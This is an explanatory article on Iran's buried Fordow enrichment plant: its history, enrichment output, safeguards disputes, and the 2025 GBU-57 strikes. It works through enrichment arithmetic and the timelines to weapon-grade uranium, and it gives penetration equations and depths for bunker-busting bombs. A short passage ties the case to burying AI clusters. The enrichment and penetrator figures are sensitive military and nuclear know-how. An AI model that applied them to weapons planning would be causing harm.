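# Fordow: Iran's buried enrichment plant, the 2025 bunker-buster strikes, and what they imply for burying AI clusters

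## What was inside the mountain at Fordow, and what does it do?

Fordow is an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain near Qom, about 96 km south of Tehran. Iran acknowledged it in 2009, after Western intelligence agencies had found it. By early 2025 it was producing the bulk of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. On 22 June 2025 American bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators (MOPs) on it. Each MOP weighs about 13,600 kg and burrows into the ground before it explodes. No inspector has been inside since, and the extent of the damage is still disputed.

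### How enrichment works

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with up to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. Enrichment means raising that share, which is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and the only useful difference between them is their weight.

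A chemical plant first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a solid that becomes a gas when gently heated. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium. A molecule containing uranium-238 weighs 352 atomic mass units and one containing uranium-235 weighs 349, a difference of less than 1%.

The gas then goes into a centrifuge, where a tall, thin tube called the rotor spins in a vacuum inside a fixed casing. In the IR-1, Iran's oldest model, the rotor turns roughly a thousand times a second, and its wall moves at about the speed of sound in air. The spin presses the gas outward, and the heavier molecules concentrate slightly more near the wall. A slow circulation up and down the tube increases this separation until the gas at one end is slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas at the other. One scoop draws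 off the richer gas as product, and another removes the poorer gas, called tails.

A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and handles little gas, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. Machines side by side carry more gas, and groups of machines one after another enrich it further. Each group passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back. An IR-1 cascade at Fordow had 174 machines. Iran also enriched in separate steps, with one set of cascades taking uranium to 5%, another from 5% to 20%, and another from 20% to 60%.

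### Why 60% is most of the way to 90%

Uranium enriched to 60% is much more than two-thirds of the way to 90%, measured by the atoms that have to be removed. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238, and keeps all 7. To reach 5%, it has to remove about 860 of the heavier atoms. By 20% it has removed about 965, and by 60% about 988, which leaves only about four more to remove to reach 90%.

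Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They give each batch of uranium a value that depends on its share x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is then the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in, with each batch weighted by its mass:

SWU = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

Here P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed. Making one kilogram of 60% uranium from natural uranium, with tails of 0.3%, takes about 145 kg of feed and 125 SWU. Enriching 60% uranium to 90%, with tails of 20%, takes 1.75 kg of feed and 2.2 SWU per kilogram of product. Making that 1.75 kg of feed took about 219 SWU, so the last step adds around 1%. The choice of tails barely matters, since lowering them to 5% raises the last step to only 3.1 SWU.

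*Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, a brief from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that one IR-1 centrifuge does 0.44 separative work units (SWU) a year, based on inspectors' data from Iran's older plant at Natanz. Three thousand of them would do 1,320 SWU a year. To make 20 kg of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for one weapon, they would need a little over three years to turn natural uranium into the required 35 kg at 60%, then about 12 days to enrich that to 90%. Real cascades waste some work and take time to fill and re-pipe, so the final step would take longer than 12 days, but still far less time than the first.

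Iran's early planning also gave most of the cascades to the first stage of enrichment. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019), in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, studied papers from the Iranian nuclear archive that Israel seized in 2018. One early layout for the site showed 18 cascades, which they read as twelve to enrich from 3% to 20%, four from 20% to 60%, and two from 60% to 90%. A plant of this size is much better suited to finishing enrichment than to doing the bulk of the work. They calculated that it would make less than 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, but about 30 kg if another plant supplied it with uranium already at 3%.

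### Why the machines break easily

A centrifuge rotor is a thin-walled tube that holds a great deal of energy and spins very close to its casing. It tolerates little besides steady spinning, and a sharp jolt through the floor can knock it off its axis. If it touches the casing at full speed, it breaks apart and can wreck neighbouring machines.

Losing power can also destroy centrifuges, though more slowly. A long rotor resonates at certain speeds, which makes it shake. Operators normally take each machine through those speeds quickly and under control, both when starting it and when stopping it. If the electricity fails without warning, the rotors coast down at their own pace, and some shake badly enough to break, though many may survive. Enrichment plants have backup power largely to prevent this damage.

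A bomb can therefore stop the work in a centrifuge hall without reaching it. Within days of the American strike, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects declared nuclear sites, said he believed Fordow's centrifuges were "no longer operational", according to Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025). Nobody from his agency had been inside, but the inference was reasonable given how centrifuges fail.

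### The plant

The tunnels originally belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*, the plant has two enrichment halls, each designed for eight cascades of IR-1 centrifuges, with about 3,000 centrifuges in all. Satellite images in the BBC's *Iran’s secretive nuclear site that only a US bomb could hit* show six tunnel entrances and one large support building outside.

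The "two halls" may be a single space. The archive drawings that Albright and his co-authors examined show one gallery, 250 m long and 13 m wide. When inspectors first entered in October 2009, they saw two distinct groups of equipment, but it is unclear whether a wall stood between them. *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives the plant's area as about 54,000 square feet (5,000 square metres), which is smaller than a football pitch.

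By 2025 Iran had filled all 16 places. Six cascades still held IR-1 machines. The other ten held the IR-6, a newer model that does several times as much work per machine. Thirteen of the 16 were running when inspectors checked on 28 May 2025, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out what each group was doing:

| Hall | Machines running | Feed | Product |
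|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | up to 870 IR-6, in five cascades | natural uranium | up to 5% |
| Unit 2 | up to 1,044 IR-1, in six cascades | up to 5% | up to 20% |
| Unit 2 | up to 350 IR-6, in two cascades | up to 20% | up to 60% |

The two cascades in the bottom row mattered most. In December 2024 Iran began feeding them 20% uranium instead of 5%, and their output rose to more than 34 kg of 60% uranium a month. Between early February and mid-May 2025 Fordow produced 166.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 60%, while the pilot plant at Natanz, the only other source, produced 19.2 kg. So about nine-tenths of the new 60% material came from the 350 centrifuges in these two cascades.

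That pace could not have lasted, because over the same months Fordow consumed 560 kg of hexafluoride at 20% and made only 68 kg. The September issue of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts Iran's reserve of 20% material at 184 kg of uranium on 13 June, down 90 kg in four weeks. At that rate it would have run out in about two months. This may explain a letter Iran sent the IAEA on 12 June, the day before Israel began its attacks. In it, Iran said it meant to feed Unit 1 with 5% uranium and make 20% there as well, and to replace the old IR-1 machines with IR-6s. Inspectors had made their last visit two days earlier and found the same number of cascades running as in May.

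### How deep it is

The overburden, the rock and soil between the halls and the surface, is usually given as 80 to 90 m thick. The BBC and *The US Strike on Iran’s Nuclear Sites*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), both use this figure without saying who calculated it. Popular accounts often credit the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington group that David Albright runs, but don't explain how the figure was derived. *Attacking Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt, 2025) gives 250 to 300 feet (76 to 91 m), which could well be the same estimate in other units. *The Challenges Involved in Military Strikes Against Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, by Dolzikova and Bronk, says that the precise depths of Iran's underground sites are not publicly known and gives 80 to 100 m for Fordow, based on public reporting and analysis.

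Outsiders generally estimate how much rock covers a tunnel by taking the height of the ridge from satellite elevation data and subtracting the height of the tunnel entrance, assuming that the tunnel runs level. Noon Post, a news site, does this for another Iranian mountain site, near Natanz. The ridge there is at about 1,590 m, the western entrances at 1,512 m and the eastern ones at 1,445 m, which gives about 78 m of cover above the western route and 145 m above the eastern one.

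The estimate also depends on the tunnel being level. *Midnight Hammer*, on the blog bmanalysis, reports that Bloomberg used this kind of elevation data to put Fordow at a depth of around 100 m, and warns that a three-degree slope could shift the answer by dozens of metres. The blog is a weak source, but the geometry is easy to check. A three-degree slope changes the depth by about 5 m for every 100 m of tunnel, so an error of dozens of metres requires a tunnel several hundred metres long. A 250-metre gallery under uneven ground also has no single depth. The true figure is probably somewhere near 80 to 90 m, but nobody has shown in public that it is known that precisely.

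### Natanz and Isfahan

Fordow was one of three main sites in the programme, and the United States struck all three on the same night. Natanz, further south, was the bulk enrichment site, where most of Iran's cascades enriched natural uranium up to 5%. Isfahan was the chemical site, where Iran converted uranium concentrate into the hexafluoride used in the centrifuges and turned enriched uranium into other forms such as reactor fuel.

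The plants divided the work this way because of how much separative work each stage of enrichment takes. Before the war, by the IAEA's count, Iran had 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, and only 16 of the cascades were at Fordow. From February to May 2025, the main Natanz plant made 2,671 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 5%, compared with 229 kg at Fordow.

Natanz was also far easier to reach. *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) puts its main centrifuge halls only eight metres below ground. Eisenstadt gives a similar depth of 25 feet, though the BBC gives about 20 m. On any of these figures, the cascades that did the long early part of the enrichment had only thin cover, unlike the few under the mountain at Fordow that did the short late part.

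### Why the case comes up in discussions of AI

Some analysts of AI competition expect governments to treat the largest AI clusters, the sets of linked chips that train and run leading models, as military targets. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A government that took such threats seriously might consider burying its clusters. Fordow offers a recent precedent, since Iran buried an enrichment plant there and the United States bombed it in 2025 with its heaviest penetrating bomb. The comparison is loose because a hall of centrifuges uses very little electricity next to a large AI cluster, which must also get rid of all the power it draws as heat.

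## Why did Iran put the plant under a mountain?

Iran said it built Fordow because it feared an attack on Natanz. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) quotes a letter of 28 October 2009 in which Iran said that growing threats had led it to decide to set up "contingency centers" for various organisations. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the civilian body in charge of the nuclear programme, asked for one as a reserve enrichment plant, so that enrichment "shall not be suspended" if someone bombed Natanz. It received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and began construction then.

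American officials gave a different account at a White House briefing on 25 September 2009. They said that Iran had meant the plant to be secret from the start, and that it was too small to make commercial sense but "the right size" for a bomb or two a year.

Both could be true, since a state that wants a secret bomb plant also has good reason to protect it from attack. Most of the evidence about Iran's motives concerns when it began building and how much the plant could produce.

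### The site's first purpose

Iran's stated start date of 2007 is hard to reconcile with satellite images. The IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments had also told the agency that design work on the plant began in 2006.

The early digging does not by itself disprove Iran's claim that it took over a site built for something else. The Institute for Science and International Security once leaned towards that account. Its *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* suggested that the tunnel entrances visible between 2004 and June 2006 might have had nothing to do with enrichment, and that the atomic organisation later chose Fordow from among many military tunnels. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the institute put the start of construction between June 2006 and June 2007.

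In the archive that Israel seized in 2018, Albright and colleagues found a photograph of Fordow's support buildings, taken in 2004 or earlier and labelled as part of a project called Al Ghadir. Al Ghadir was part of the Amad Plan, Iran's secret programme of the early 2000s to build five nuclear warheads. A planning table from 2002 schedules work on the enrichment plant from September 2001 to March 2004. It shows that Iran was already behind, having done none of the work when it should have finished a tenth.

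The archive also indicates that the plant was meant to make weapon-grade uranium. Under a draft agreement from about 2001, the atomic organisation was to supply uranium enriched to 3% to the Defence Ministry, which would take over enriching it to more than 90%. Another paper puts the planned output at 45 kg of weapon-grade uranium hexafluoride a year, which contains about 30 kg of uranium, enough for one or two bombs. The tunnel drawings include traps to catch blast and debris if bombs hit the entrances. Iran was therefore planning to make weapons and preparing for an air attack several years before the threats it cited in 2009.

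Israel chose which papers to show, and Albright knows the output figure only from Israeli briefers. But the drawings match the tunnel entrances in satellite images, and the IAEA had pictures of the early construction long before Israel took the archive. The agency now holds the whole archive, yet its comprehensive assessment of May 2025 left out Fordow's origin in the weapons programme. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) criticises this omission.

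Iran's intentions for the plant after 2003 are less clear, because the archive has nothing on it from after Iran cut back the Amad Plan that year. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. In the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, prepared for the 2009 announcement, they said that Fordow did not contradict this. They also thought that Iran's civilian atomic organisation was developing the plant, even though it was on a military base.

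Some inspectors suspected a worse motive after their first visit, in October 2009. According to *Summary of Report*, by Albright, Pabian and Stricker, the pipes in one part of the plant matched Iran's declared plan to make low-enriched uranium. In the other part, workers were tearing out the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the feed area, where ovens heat cylinders of uranium hexafluoride into gas. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens. Two weeks later, all the pipes were gone.

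The size of the feed area matters because highly enriched uranium has to stay in small containers, since too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, while natural uranium can go in large cylinders. A hall with a small feed area therefore suits the last steps towards weapon grade, and several inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting such a hall.

There is some evidence against them. A government later obtained a cascade drawing, reportedly from 2007, that showed a design for low-enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues suspect the drawing was a cover story or one of two alternative designs. In its report three weeks after the visit, the IAEA mentioned no stripped pipes and confirmed that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted. The weapons purpose is well supported up to 2003 but only plausible for 2009.

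### What 3,000 centrifuges could do

Fordow is too small to have been meant for fuelling power stations. Iran designed Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges to fuel a single reactor at Bushehr. Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists calculated in Nuclear Engineering International that Fordow's 3,000 IR-1s would need close to a century to make one year's fuel for a large reactor.

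Barzashka and Oelrich thought the plant was also too small for weapons because, starting from natural uranium, it would need more than 3.4 years to make enough material for one bomb. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, put the time at roughly one year. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) estimated two years for one bomb and ten years for five.

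Much of this disagreement is about how much uranium a bomb needs. Barzashka and Oelrich used the IAEA's "significant quantity", which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Albright and Brannan counted 12 to 14 kg of weapon-grade uranium as almost enough for a crude weapon. They also assumed each centrifuge did 0.6 to 0.7 SWU a year, while Barzashka and Oelrich assumed 0.44. If a bomb takes 15 kg and the tails are 0.5%, as Albright and Brannan assumed, the plant could produce enough uranium for one bomb in about 21 months even at the lower output.

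The two sides disagree much less if the plant starts with uranium that is already slightly enriched, as the archive papers planned. Barzashka and Oelrich estimated that Fordow could then produce a significant quantity in about a year. At 90% enrichment, that is about 28 kg of uranium, close to the 30 kg in the Iranian paper.

But Iran would have needed a source of low-enriched uranium, and the obvious one was Natanz, where inspectors were watching. Barzashka and Oelrich argued that the inspectors would notice the missing uranium before Iran could finish a bomb. Albright and Brannan replied that Iran would expect to be caught and would want a plant that could keep working through the air strikes that followed, so the mountain would still be useful after Iran was caught.

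Fordow's size is consistent with Iran's explanation if Iran simply wanted to keep enriching after an attack. Barzashka and Oelrich thought the plant too small to be a useful backup, since it would have had one-eighteenth as many machines as the full Natanz plant. But Natanz was far from full. On 2 November 2009 Iran was feeding uranium into only 3,936 centrifuges there, and Fordow could have replaced about three-quarters of them.

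Fordow might also have discouraged an attack on Natanz, since bombing Natanz would achieve less if Iran could keep enriching uranium elsewhere. Barzashka and Oelrich argued that other countries threatened Natanz because it could help make bombs, so a backup could deter them only if it could do the same. Even a purely defensive Fordow would have been large enough to make weapons, so its size doesn't show which motive Iran had.

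### How the secret came out

Western intelligence agencies had watched the tunnels for years without agreeing what they were for. Satellite images from late 2007 made one agency more suspicious, and another then gathered more information, probably from human sources. By early 2009 the United States, Britain, France and Israel were confident that Iran was fitting out a centrifuge plant there. That summer the American, British and French governments began preparing a joint briefing for the IAEA.

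On 21 September 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency in a letter that it was building a "new pilot fuel enrichment plant", but gave few details. Four days later, US President Barack Obama, French President Nicolas Sarkozy and British Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced the site publicly.

It is uncertain whether Iran wrote because it knew it was about to be exposed. Officials at the White House briefing said Iran had learned that the secret was out. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* said only that Iran may have feared this. In a question-and-answer document from the same day, the government wrote "We do not know" in response to why Iran had come forward.

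Inspectors found the plant at an advanced stage of construction a month later, but it had no centrifuges. Iran began enriching there on 14 December 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran still not cooperating with IAEA*. The plant was therefore exposed almost 27 months before it did any enrichment. Once exposed, it was protected only by the rock above it and whatever air defences Iran put around it.

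### Did Iran have to declare it sooner?

Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires it to provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" into a new plant. A supplementary rule called Code 3.1 sets the deadline. The original 1976 version allowed states to wait until 180 days before the first uranium arrived. This gave inspectors too little time to prepare, so in 1992 the IAEA changed the rule to require notice as soon as a state decided to build. Iran accepted the new version in February 2003, after the exposure of Natanz, and announced on 29 March 2007 that it was returning to the original.

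Iran had given plenty of notice under the old rule, since it did not expect to start the plant until 2011. Informed Comment (2009) reported that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad made this argument. Under the new rule, Iran was about two years late, even by its own account of when construction began. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether Iran could return to the old rule without the IAEA's consent.

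Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change, but its case was the weaker one. Acton (2009) replied in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that parliament had not ratified the original rule either, and that Iran had accepted other changes to its inspection arrangements without a vote. The IAEA also held that neither side could change the rule alone.

The seriousness of the breach is less clear. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) had considered the same question about two reactors in March, six months before Iran declared Fordow. It found that Iran was breaking its supplementary arrangements. But it was "difficult to conclude" that following the old rule broke the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had accepted that rule as good enough for some 22 years. In its November report on Fordow, the agency again accused Iran only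 of acting inconsistently with the supplementary arrangements.

American officials also argued that Iran had started building before March 2007, while it still accepted the new rule, so its later change of mind was irrelevant. The journalist Gareth Porter disputed this in *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (Common Dreams, 2009). He pointed out that American intelligence agencies had judged in November 2007 that Iran's covert enrichment work probably had not restarted by the middle of that year.

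Porter thought Iran had stopped giving early notice because it feared an attack. On 27 March 2007 the United States began a large naval exercise in the Gulf with two aircraft carriers, and Iran sent its letter to the IAEA two days later. Hamidreza Taraghi, a politician from a party in the governing coalition, then said that Iran should not volunteer information about its nuclear sites because the Americans might misuse it. This is a believable reason for the timing of the letter, but papers in the archive, which came to light long after Porter wrote, date the project to several years before the naval exercise.

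Iran could still argue that it abandoned the first project in 2003 and made a new decision in 2007, but construction resumed in 2006, which makes this harder to believe. The UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran stop all enrichment-related work, so building the plant defied the Council whichever version of Code 3.1 applied.

### From reserve plant to main source of 60% uranium

Iran repeatedly changed the plant's declared purpose. In October 2009 it said all 16 cascades would make uranium enriched to up to 5%. A year later it wanted only eight cascades for this, and space for research in the other hall. In June 2011 it switched to making uranium enriched to 20%, and a fourth declaration covered both enrichment levels. Albright and colleagues see these changes as a government struggling to find a civilian excuse for the plant. Iran also had a simpler reason to move to 20%,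 because it had been making this material at the Natanz pilot plant since 2010 and Fordow offered far better protection for the same work.

By early 2014 Iran had installed about 2,700 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow and had been using 696 of them to enrich uranium to 20%. An interim agreement with the United States and five other powers then stopped the 20% enrichment. The full nuclear deal of 2015 let Iran keep 1,044 centrifuges, in six cascades in one wing, but barred it from enriching uranium or storing nuclear material at Fordow for 15 years. Two of the cascades were to make stable isotopes for medicine and industry, and the other four were to stand idle.

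The negotiators failed to get Iran to close Fordow, but they did confine Iran's enrichment to Natanz, where it could run 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges in halls that were much easier to bomb. Iran clearly still valued the mountain site, since it stationed S-300 anti-aircraft missiles there in 2016 even though the plant was not enriching uranium.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, at first to 5%. On 31 December 2020 it told the IAEA that it would resume enriching to 20% there under a new law, and it started within days. It began enriching to 60% at Natanz in April 2021 and at Fordow in November 2022.

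In January 2023 inspectors discovered that Iran had changed the connections between two IR-6 cascades at Fordow without telling them. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA later said it had no further questions. The particles showed how close the cascades could come to weapon grade, but they did not mean that Iran had a stock of such material.

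In June 2024 Iran began installing eight more IR-6 cascades, enough to fill the hall that the 2015 deal had emptied. On 5 December it switched to 20% feed, which drove up Fordow's output of 60% uranium. Albright and Burkhard (2024) called the increase dangerous in *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran*.

Over these years Fordow took on more of the work that other governments most wanted to stop. Its limited space mattered less as the enrichment level rose, because Natanz could do the early stages, which are most of the work.

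### What burial cost Iran

The clearest drawback was that Iran could not easily add halls at Fordow. Even enlarging the feed area in 2009 meant cutting more rock. To get more enrichment from the same tunnels, Iran had to develop better centrifuges, and one of these, the IR-6, reached the plant in large numbers only many years later. Iran could also expand by digging more sites. Oelrich argued in FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow* that the plant made little sense except as one of several, and days after he and Barzashka first published this idea, Iran announced ten more enrichment plants. By June 2025, Natanz and Fordow were still its only declared working enrichment plants.

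Fordow also took a long time to build. Iran originally planned to finish it in March 2004 but began enriching there more than seven years later. Even counting from 2007, when Iran says construction began, it took over four years. It is hard to know how much of this time was due to the mountain, because politics interrupted the work after 2003 and exposure in 2009 may have forced a redesign. Natanz, whose halls are much shallower, was already under construction when it became public in 2002 and did not start operating until February 2007, though politics interrupted work there as well.

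Secret burial also made other governments trust Iran less. After the disclosure, the IAEA said it had less confidence that Iran was not hiding other plants. On 27 November 2009, its board passed a resolution urging Iran to clarify Fordow's purpose and when the project began, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Barzashka and Oelrich compared a protected plant to insurance, which costs money but reduces a risk. But they thought Iran could have lowered the chance of an attack more effectively by being open with inspectors.

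Rock offered some protection whatever other governments believed, whereas openness would have worked only if they believed Iran and held back. But burying the plant also gave American planners a specific problem to solve. In Iran International's *US military says attacks on Iran nuclear site planned*, General Dan Caine says that an officer at the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency realised more than a decade before the 2025 attack that the United States had no weapon able to reach the plant effectively, and began the work that led to the strike.

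## How deep can a bunker-buster bomb reach?

The MOP can burrow about 60 m into soft ground but probably only 8 to 12 m into solid, medium-strength rock. Fordow's halls lie under about 80 to 90 m of mountain, so a single bomb could not have dug down to them.

The larger, well-known figure is 200 feet (61 m). According to Al-Monitor (2025), the US military describes the bomb as "designed to penetrate up to 200 feet underground before exploding". That description doesn't specify the type of ground, which can change the depth tenfold.

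### What stops a bomb in the ground

A penetrating bomb is a thick steel case with a pointed nose and a fairly small amount of explosive inside. It falls from high altitude, hits the ground at several hundred metres a second and keeps going until it has used up its energy pushing earth or rock aside. A delayed fuze then sets it off.

Suppose the ground pushes back on the nose with a steady pressure R. A bomb of mass m and frontal area A, hitting at speed V, arrives with energy ½mV² and loses R·A of it for every metre it travels. It therefore stops after a distance

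D = (m / A) · V² / 2R

A bomb's weight matters only relative to the width of the hole it has to make. Penetrators are long and thin because extra length adds weight without widening the hole, so the bomb goes deeper. Extra width also adds weight, but the bomb then has to make a bigger hole and goes no deeper.

Real ground resists harder the faster the bomb moves, because the bomb also has to fling material aside, so depth rises more slowly than V². Engineers deal with this by fitting equations to test results. The best-known equation comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that began studying earth penetration in 1960. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, published the latest version in feet and pounds. In metric units, with the constant from the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), it is

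D = 0.0000175 · S · N · (m / A)^0.7 · (V − 30.5)

- D is the distance the bomb travels through the ground, in metres.
- S is how easily the material lets a bomb through, from below 1 for strong rock to more than 20 for very soft clay.
- N describes the nose, and runs from 0.56 for a flat face to about 1 for a long point.
- m / A is the bomb's mass over its frontal area, in kilograms per square metre.
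- V is the impact speed, in metres per second.

This form applies to heavy bombs that hit at about 60 to 1,220 m/s. It also assumes the bomb stays in one piece and travels roughly straight.

For rock, Young gives S = 12 / (f·Q)^0.3, where f is the crushing strength of an uncracked sample in pounds per square inch and Q is a judgement of how sound the rock is as a whole, from 0.1 for very poor rock to 1. Doubling the strength cuts the depth by only 19%. Cracks matter as much as strength, and a bomb travels 57% further in highly fractured rock (Q = 0.2) than in massive rock (Q = 0.9).

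But Young warned that cracks may do more to break the bomb or turn it off course than to let it in. Raymond Jeanloz, a Berkeley professor who helped write the National Research Council study, makes the same point about deflection in NPR's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025). A mountainside causes similar trouble, because a bomb works best when it hits the surface almost square on. The designers of one American penetrator of the late 1980s wanted it to hit within 10 degrees of perpendicular.

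How hard a bomb can hit is also limited, because it has to survive the impact. The National Research Council calculated that a 411 kg design could penetrate 3.7 m into medium-strength rock. The calculation limited the bomb's speed to 700 m/s because its internal parts could withstand no more than 10,000 times the force of gravity.

### What the equation gives for the MOP

The MOP weighs 13,600 kg and has a published diameter of about 0.8 m, which gives roughly 27,000 kg per square metre of frontal area. Its impact speed is less certain. The National Research Council took 500 m/s as a reasonable maximum for a heavy bomb dropped from high altitude. The table shows results for that speed and for about the speed of sound, both calculated for a long pointed nose (N = 1).

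| Material | S | Depth at 340 m/s | Depth at 500 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silty clay | 8 | 55 m | 83 m |
| Gravel or uncemented sand | 5 | 34 m | 52 m |
| Weak rock | 1.3 | 9 m | 14 m |
| Concrete, typical | 0.9 | 6 m | 9 m |
| Medium-strength rock | 0.76 | 5 m | 8 m |

NPR's science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel ran the same equation after the strike and got 80 m in silty clay and 7.9 m in medium-strength rock.

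The figures for rock could be quite inaccurate. Young put the error of the equation itself at about 10%, but the error in S for rock at 20% to 100%, depending on how much is known about the rock. In some tests penetrators went up to 50% deeper than predicted, which would take the MOP to about 12 m in medium-strength rock and 20 m in weak rock, still far short of 60 m. Schiff used a different equation in *Nuclear Bunker Busters*, a post on a personal blog, and also concluded that the bomb gets less than 20 m into rock.

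So the 60 m figure is believable for clay or sand. Analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, gave the BBC that figure for earth, and put the depth in concrete at about 18 m. Some writers omit the material or change it. The Cipher Brief gives the MOP's reach as up to 60 m of reinforced concrete, perhaps because 18 m is 60 feet and somebody mixed up the units. By Young's equation, the bomb would have to hit typical concrete at about 3,000 m/s to go that deep, six times the National Research Council's maximum.

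Even the 18 m figure is doubtful. Schiff points out that the usual published figures are 18 m for concrete of ordinary strength and 2.4 m for concrete twice as strong, and that they can't both be right. Young's equation makes the mismatch look worse, because it predicts that doubling the strength reduces the depth by only a fifth, from about 7.5 m to 6 m for thick slabs with ordinary reinforcement.

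The equation also shows that the MOP's size adds little to its depth. The National Research Council calculated that a slim 2,668 kg bomb would reach 7.5 m in the same medium-strength rock. That is almost as deep as the MOP, which is five times as heavy, because the two have nearly the same weight per square metre of nose. But the slim bomb was designed for a nuclear warhead, which takes up little room. The MOP is a conventional bomb and needs space for its explosive, which weighs about 2,300 kg according to Steve Ganyard, a retired colonel quoted by Good Morning America.

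### How the MOP came about

The Air Force and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that studies buried targets, began work on the bomb in 2004 and flight-tested it from 2008 to 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)*. The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future* names Fordow as the main reason for the design, but Fordow more likely shaped later upgrades than the original bomb, since Western governments became confident only in early 2009 that the tunnels held a centrifuge plant.

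B-2 bombers dropped test MOPs in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and four more in 2017 to check one of those upgrades. Since 2018 the main effort has gone into a "smart" fuze, which can respond to the bomb's depth and the hardness of the material around it, and can set the bomb off on a chosen floor. With a simpler fuze, planners need to know in advance how deep the room is.

That work went slowly. In *Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP) Modification*, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) reports that the Air Force missed the tests it had planned for 2021 and 2022, halved its small-scale lethality tests, and began building a new underground test target only in fiscal year 2025. The type of fuze in the bombs dropped in June 2025 is not public.

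The MOP's performance in hard rock is also secret, but there is one eyewitness account of a test. In The War Zone's *Los Alamos Scientist’s Insights On The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2025), Gary Stradling, a retired Los Alamos scientist, describes visiting the White Sands range in New Mexico in about 2012. He stood beside a hole that a MOP had made in a mountaintop, very close to the painted crosshair. The hole went down into a chamber that engineers had mined in the rock to imitate a hardened site. This shows that a MOP can break into a room in solid rock, but Stradling did not say how deep the room was. A chamber 10 m down would fit both his account and Young's equation.

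The Air Force keeps secret how many of the bombs it has. In February 2026 it was finalising a deal with Boeing, worth more than $100 million, to replace those used on Iran (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon to Restock Massive Ordinance Penetrator Bombs Dropped by B-2s on Iran*). If the deal covers only the 14 bombs dropped on Fordow and Natanz, each replacement costs over $7 million. The Air Force has also ordered a prototype of a successor.

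### What the explosion does below the bomb

A bomb can wreck a room without reaching it, because the explosion sends a shock through the rock. This shock is much stronger when the bomb is buried, because nearly all of its energy goes into the ground instead of most of it being lost to the air. The National Research Council estimated that a 300-kiloton nuclear weapon exploding 3 m down shakes the ground as hard as a weapon 20 times as powerful, about 6 megatons, exploding on the surface.

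The gain from burying an explosion levels off at a shallow depth, and the smaller the explosion, the shallower that depth is. By the same nuclear rule of thumb, a charge the size of the MOP's gets the full benefit less than a metre down. The bomb is over 6 m long, so once it has buried itself, going deeper helps only by bringing the explosion closer to the target.

Closeness matters because shock fades fast in rock. It spreads over a larger area as it travels and loses energy crushing and cracking the rock, while layers and joints reflect and scatter what is left. The National Research Council estimated that the 300-kiloton weapon in granite would have an even chance of collapsing a tunnel 10 to 20 m across at a distance of about 400 m. The peak stress would be a quarter as high about 100 m farther away.

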